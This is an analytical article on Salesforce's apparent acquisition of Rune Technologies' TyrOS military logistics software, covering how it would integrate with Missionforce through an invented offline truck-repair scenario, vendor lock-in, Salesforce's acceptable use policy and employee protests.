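Rune has little effect on this argument. Even if it brought in $25 million a year, that would be about 0.05 percent of Salesforce's revenue and less than the $150 million range in Salesforce's full-year forecast. Salesforce can also easily afford the purchase, which would take about 25 percent of its free cash flow from one weak quarter if it paid entirely in cash.

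Rune offers Salesforce some protection from the loss of office seats, because the Army's need for fuel and ammunition does not depend on how many office workers companies employ. But AI may also make TyrOS easier to copy, as the soldier's AI-built maintenance application at Ivy Mass suggests. A forecasting program that works on a disconnected laptop is harder to build and to get through a security review, so Rune probably has more time before it is copied than the makers of simpler tools do. The price depends on years of future sales, so how much more time Rune has is one of the main uncertainties in it.

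## How Rune's software would connect to Missionforce

Salesforce hopes to sell TyrOS to its existing military customers and to give Rune's customers a link from field units to headquarters. Customers would benefit only if TyrOS and Missionforce exchange records well enough that staff can stop copying them by hand.

### What Missionforce sells

Missionforce sells Salesforce's business software, adapted for government and run in secure data centres. Its best-documented Army work involves personnel rather than supplies. Salesforce says it modernised the main call centre for Army Human Resources Command, which manages soldiers' careers, four months early and more than $1 million under budget. The Air Force's vehicle software is closer to what Rune does.

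In September 2026, Salesforce announced several additions, some with OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's models are to work inside Salesforce's public-sector software, and staff will be able to start Missionforce tasks by typing a request into ChatGPT. Nvidia's models and computing equipment are meant to let agencies train AI on their own data, including on networks with no outside connection.

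| Product | Users | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Army personnel call centre | Soldiers, civilian staff and families | In use by January 2026 |
| Air Force vehicle software | Staff on air bases | In use |
| Army recruiting tools | An organisation of 28,000 people | Partly in use in January 2026 |
| AI assistants for personnel staff | 3,000 Army staff | Salesforce was installing them in January 2026 |
| Policy Engine, Operations and Field Operations | Government agencies | Announced in September 2026, with no named user |
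| OpenAI models and ChatGPT access | Government agencies | Planned |
| Nvidia models | Agencies with sensitive data | Under development |

Policy Engine turns approved policy documents into rules that a computer can apply, and a person must approve the rules before an agency uses them. The other two new products overlap with TyrOS. According to the release, AI agents in Missionforce Operations search several depots for a spare part and prepare the transfer papers. Field Operations & Asset Management schedules repairs and has a mobile app that works offline. Salesforce will have to tell customers which product a maintenance unit should use when its network fails. TyrOS would still add offline forecasting, which is much more complex than a form that a mechanic can fill in offline.

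The release contains many statements about what products "will" do, with a note that customers should base purchases on what is currently available. The same caution applies to the planned connection with Rune.

### Who would keep which records

Salesforce plans for Missionforce to hold the records at headquarters while TyrOS supports units in the field. Salesforce says Missionforce also covers strategic planning, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Deal Would Add Rune’s Logistics Software for Military Units* (2026).

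The Army's system of record for supplies is Global Combat Support System-Army (GCSS-Army), which runs on software from SAP, a Salesforce competitor. Soldiers' personnel and pay records are in another system, built on Oracle's software. Missionforce, which Salesforce calls the system of record, can hold copies of these records or keep its own record of a request for help. But connecting TyrOS to Missionforce does not connect it to the Army's spare-parts records. Someone also has to link either TyrOS or Missionforce to GCSS-Army, and Rune was still working on its own link in 2026.

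Dina reports that Salesforce also calls Rune's tools "super intelligence". AI researchers normally use that term for a system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Salesforce seems to be using it as a marketing label, since TyrOS does only one specialised job.

### A repair request from a disconnected unit

An invented example shows what a full connection would involve. A transport company loses its network at 8 a.m. on Monday, and an hour later the alternator fails on one of its trucks. A soldier enters the fault in TyrOS on a laptop, and the company's planners stop assigning work to the truck. The company has no spare alternator and no mechanic qualified to fit one, so it requests both. The request stays on the laptop until the network returns at 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

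Staff at headquarters then need to open a repair job in the maintenance records, find an alternator in the supply records and a mechanic in the personnel records. They can do this only if the systems identify things the same way. The soldier entered the truck as B14, the number painted on its bumper, but the maintenance records use a serial number, and another unit may have its own B14. "Alternator" has to be converted to a National Stock Number, the 13-digit code the military uses to order an item, and the right one may depend on when the truck was built. The company also has a code, and if the company is temporarily attached to another brigade, the supply system may send the part to its home base.

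Software can translate between these names, but people must build the translation tables and keep them correct. Sensor data could help, because a reading from the truck's electronics can carry its serial number. The Army also wants common standards. In September 2025 Rune Technologies announced a research agreement with two Army organisations to develop them, and to work with other companies to connect logistics systems. In the release, Colonel Paul Smith, an Army official, called existing systems "fragmented" and said this harmed operations. A finished standard would make Salesforce's job much easier, but rivals could use it too.

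Next, engineers have to set access rights. The officer handling the request needs to see that a mechanic, Sergeant Lee, is qualified and free from Wednesday, but not Lee's home address or the medical reason another mechanic is unavailable. TyrOS and Missionforce probably define users' roles differently, so engineers also have to match the roles in one system to those in the other.

The outage makes this harder because a disconnected laptop can't receive changes to permissions. If a commander withdraws a soldier's access, the soldier can keep entering requests on that laptop. Headquarters could check every request against current permissions when it arrives, but it would then reject valid requests from soldiers who had since moved to another unit.

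The request may also have to cross from a classified network to an unclassified one, because a unit's location and readiness are often classified, while the military orders many ordinary parts over unclassified networks. Messages between the two pass through a cross-domain system, which checks each one against strict rules and blocks anything that shouldn't leave. Officials might allow the stock number and quantity through but not the company's position. The depot could then send the alternator to a supply base with a public address, and planners on the classified network would arrange delivery from there.

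Officials also have to consider what many harmless messages reveal together. One request for an alternator means little, but 40 from the same brigade in a week suggest that it is having trouble moving. Specialist companies make cross-domain products, which transfer data between networks with different security levels. Palantir, which has long sold software to the military, formed a partnership with one of these companies, Everfox, and Salesforce may need a similar partner.

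An official has to authorise the connection, formally accepting its security risk, before it carries real data. Approval of Salesforce's cloud does not cover a laptop in a truck, and approval of TyrOS within an Army prototype does not automatically cover a new link to Missionforce. The link also creates new risks. For example, someone who captured the laptop might use it to send headquarters false requests or look up where the depot keeps its parts. The Marine Corps could accept the Army's review or insist on its own.

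### When the records disagree

On Tuesday afternoon, the records at headquarters still list truck B14 as working, although it broke down on Monday. A planner assigned it to Wednesday's convoy at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. Keeping the newest entry would give the wrong answer, because the planner booked the truck after it broke down.

A better rule is to trust whoever is best placed to know each fact. The company's entry should prevail for the condition of its truck, the depot's for the number of alternators on its shelves, and the personnel office's for Lee's qualifications. Customers have to agree on these rules before an outage, and some of the offices involved may never have had to defer to one another.

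The same request can also arrive twice. Suppose the company reported the fault by voice radio on Monday and a clerk at headquarters typed it in. When the laptop reconnects, it sends a second request. The depot will send two alternators unless both requests have the same reference number or somebody notices the duplicate.

The company's network fails again at 4.30 p.m. on Tuesday. At 5 p.m. headquarters approves the job and arranges for Lee to arrive with the alternator on Thursday morning, but the answer can't reach the laptop. On Wednesday the company's soldiers find a mechanic in a neighbouring unit, who takes an alternator from a wrecked truck and repairs B14. They record the job as finished, but headquarters can't see that either, so on Thursday Lee makes a dangerous journey for a repair that is already done.

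Software can't prevent this while the link is down, but it can show staff how old the request is and prompt them to try the radio before Lee leaves. It should also record the part taken from the wreck. Otherwise the supply staff might cancel the order and forget that repairing the wreck would now require an alternator.

### The promise of no custom integration

Salesforce has promised to connect Rune's software to Missionforce without custom integration, so customers would not need engineers to write special code for each installation. Salesforce (2026) made a similar promise in August when it announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic, saying its AIforce product could bring business data to any AI agent "without complicated and costly integrations". The first product to use AIforce helps sales staff update customer records, which is little evidence of how well the Missionforce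 connection would work for a laptop that spends two days offline and then has to send a request across a classified network.

The promise is believable for the basic task of moving data between TyrOS and Missionforce. Salesforce will control both products, so it can build one standard connector for everyone. It also owns MuleSoft, whose software connects other companies' programs. In the repair example, a standard connector could send the request, keep it in a queue and confirm its arrival.

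Most of the other work depends on the customer. The Army has to decide who may see Lee's record, which details may leave a classified network and whose figures to use when they conflict. Its officials must also authorise the link. The Marine Corps has its own supply system, so much of the matching would have to be repeated there. Salesforce could offer settings instead of writing new code, but someone who understands both the software and the unit would still have to choose them.

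Rune's earlier projects show that making a first connection can be much quicker than finishing the work. TyrOS reportedly connected to Anduril's network within hours, but Rune still planned six months of refinement, and its work on two Army systems is to take 18 months. Both projects include more than connecting systems, so a connection alone would take less time. But writing to an official record needs more care than reading from one, because a wrong entry may cause a depot to send the wrong part, while a misread number may show an officer a wrong figure.

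### Whether TyrOS will stay open to rivals

Rune built much of its business on connections to other companies' products. TechIntelPro's *Rune Technologies Secures $24M to Revolutionize Military Logistics* (July 2025) reported that Rune had connected TyrOS to Palantir's Defense OSDK, a kit for building military applications on a shared data model, and joined Palantir's start-up programme. Palantir says the model standardises basic data across the different functions of a fighting force, which is the same kind of matching that truck B14 needed. Defense Tech Signals describes early demonstrations with two Palantir products, in which TyrOS rerouted supply convoys around threats and sent supply data to higher headquarters.

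For the Marine Corps, Rune Technologies designed TyrOS to build on the Maven Smart System from Palantir, a rival of Salesforce. Some of Rune's customers therefore already have a headquarters system for TyrOS to report to, and a Marine unit would need a good reason to add Missionforce.

Anduril is both a customer and a technical partner, and its network carries TyrOS's data in the 4th Infantry Division's prototype. Altana, which maps global supply chains, announced a partnership with Rune in September 2025 to find bottlenecks and dependence on hostile countries (Altana, 2025). In the repair example, TyrOS could warn that alternators were running low, and Altana's data might show that every manufacturer bought a component from the same foreign factory. Altana does not compete with TyrOS, so Salesforce has little reason to end that partnership.

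*Anduril alums raise $24M Series A* reports that Tuttle said TyrOS did not depend on any particular cloud or hardware. It also reports that Rune's investors include executives at both Palantir and Anduril. Salesforce will buy out at least part of their stakes, so they will have less personal interest in keeping the products connected.

Salesforce has strong reasons to keep TyrOS open for now. Most of Rune's known work depends on systems that other companies run, and if Salesforce closed those links, it could lose the Army and Marine customers it is paying for. The incentive will weaken if thousands of units come to rely on TyrOS and Missionforce together. Without cutting anyone off, Salesforce could then release new features for Missionforce first, charge rivals for access to data, or assign too few engineers to maintain the older connections.

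Buying both products from one company has advantages. If the repair request disappears between the laptop and headquarters, the Army has one supplier to call, and Salesforce can't blame another company's software. Salesforce can also test updates to both products together and give soldiers a single login. It can pay for years of support, whereas a start-up with $30 million of funding might not have survived that long.

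The same arrangement makes it harder for customers to switch to another product. TyrOS's forecasts improve with records of what each unit has used, and a replacement without them would forecast poorly at first. If Salesforce raised its prices after five years, a division might pay the increase because moving those records and retraining its staff would cost more. A security flaw in a shared login could also expose both products. TyrOS would be a tiny part of Salesforce, and managers there could lose interest in it.

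The military can reduce these risks by requiring in its orders that Salesforce document the connections other suppliers need and export a unit's full history in a usable form. It should test the export every year by loading the files into another program, since a right to the data is of little value if nobody has checked that the files work.

### Salesforce's rules on military use

Salesforce does not ban military use of its AI, but its first AI policy prohibited customers from using generative AI to develop weapons, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce Releases AI Acceptable Use Policy*. The version dated 5 August 2025 bars customers from using generative AI to develop, advertise, market, distribute or sell weapons, accessories or explosives on the US Munitions List, the government's list of military items under export control (Salesforce, 2025).

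The word "distribute" could cause trouble for Rune, because Army units have used TyrOS to plan deliveries of artillery ammunition. Read literally, the rule might cover an AI that sends shells to a battery. A narrower reading is more likely, since the rule appears under the heading "Weapons Development" and its other verbs concern making and selling arms. The rule also covers only generative AI, which produces new content such as text or code. A model that predicts ammunition use from past records would not normally count as generative AI, but Rune's planning agent, Saga, might.

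Two other rules could affect the personnel side of the repair request. Customers may not use Salesforce's AI to categorise people by health or medical condition, but armies routinely check whether soldiers are medically fit to deploy. The second rule applies to automated processes with legal or "similarly significant" effects, where a person must make the final decision and consider factors beyond the software's recommendation. That probably wouldn't cover ordering an alternator but might cover choosing Lee for a journey along a dangerous road, although the rule seems to be meant for ordinary civilian decisions such as loans.

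The policy applies to services from Salesforce and its affiliates, so it should cover TyrOS after the purchase, unless a government contract overrides it. Salesforce says it has a responsibility to understand how customers use its products. That would be difficult on a classified network or a disconnected laptop, where its staff may have no access to the records. Salesforce treats violations as a material breach of contract, but it would face great pressure not to withdraw supply software from an army during an operation. It can also change the policy by posting a new version online.

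### Objections from staff

No published objection to the Rune deal itself had appeared by early December 2026. Salesforce employees have protested about other government work, mainly immigration enforcement. In February, more than 1,400 employees backed a letter asking Benioff to cancel potential business with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026). The letter came after Benioff joked that ICE agents were monitoring foreign employees at a company event.

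HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026) reports that the employees' letter objected to Salesforce's reported offer of AI to help ICE hire 10,000 agents and check tips from the public. The hiring proposal resembles what Missionforce already does for Army recruiters. But the employees objected to ICE and its conduct, and did not ask Salesforce to stop working with the armed forces.

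The clearest published link to Missionforce is in *Marc Benioff’s ICE ‘Joke’ Sparks Huge Community Backlash* (Martin, 2026), which mentions its large Army contract in an account of the protests and Benioff's move to the political right. Martin asked Salesforce for comment but reports no reply. In an earlier dispute, more than 650 employees asked the company to reconsider a contract with the US border agency. Fortune (2018) reported that Benioff told staff he opposed separating children from their families but rejected calls to cancel the contract.

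Employee protests therefore seem unlikely to stop the Rune purchase, but they could make it harder to staff the integration. Unlike Rune's engineers, who chose to work for a defence company, many of Salesforce's joined a maker of office software and may not want to work on ammunition deliveries.

### Signs of success or failure

The first useful sign of integration would be a published list of the systems and software versions that the TyrOS connector supports, with setup instructions. Another announcement of what the products "will" do would add little. A new logo and a shared login wouldn't help the company with the broken truck, and both would be easy to produce.

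Salesforce's job advertisements may show how much custom work remains. Hiring a few engineers to maintain one connector would be consistent with its promise. If the company instead hires teams to spend months with each new division, it has probably not kept that promise, even if it never bills customers separately for the work.

Orders will show whether customers want the combination. An Air Force order would be informative because the service already keeps vehicle records in Salesforce's software and is not publicly known to use TyrOS. If only Rune's existing customers place orders, the acquisition will not have opened a new market for the product.

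New joint releases with Palantir or Anduril would suggest that TyrOS is staying open to other suppliers. A new TyrOS feature that works only with Missionforce would be a bad sign, as would a second logistics program in a system where Rune has been the only one.

The best evidence of whether the connection works would come from Army units. In an outage test like the one described earlier, testers could enter 50 repair requests on a disconnected company's laptops and report some of the same faults by radio. They would count how many requests reached the right depot, how many produced duplicate orders and how many a clerk had to retype. If clerks are still retyping requests from TyrOS into the Army's supply system a year after the purchase closes, the connection is not working as intended.
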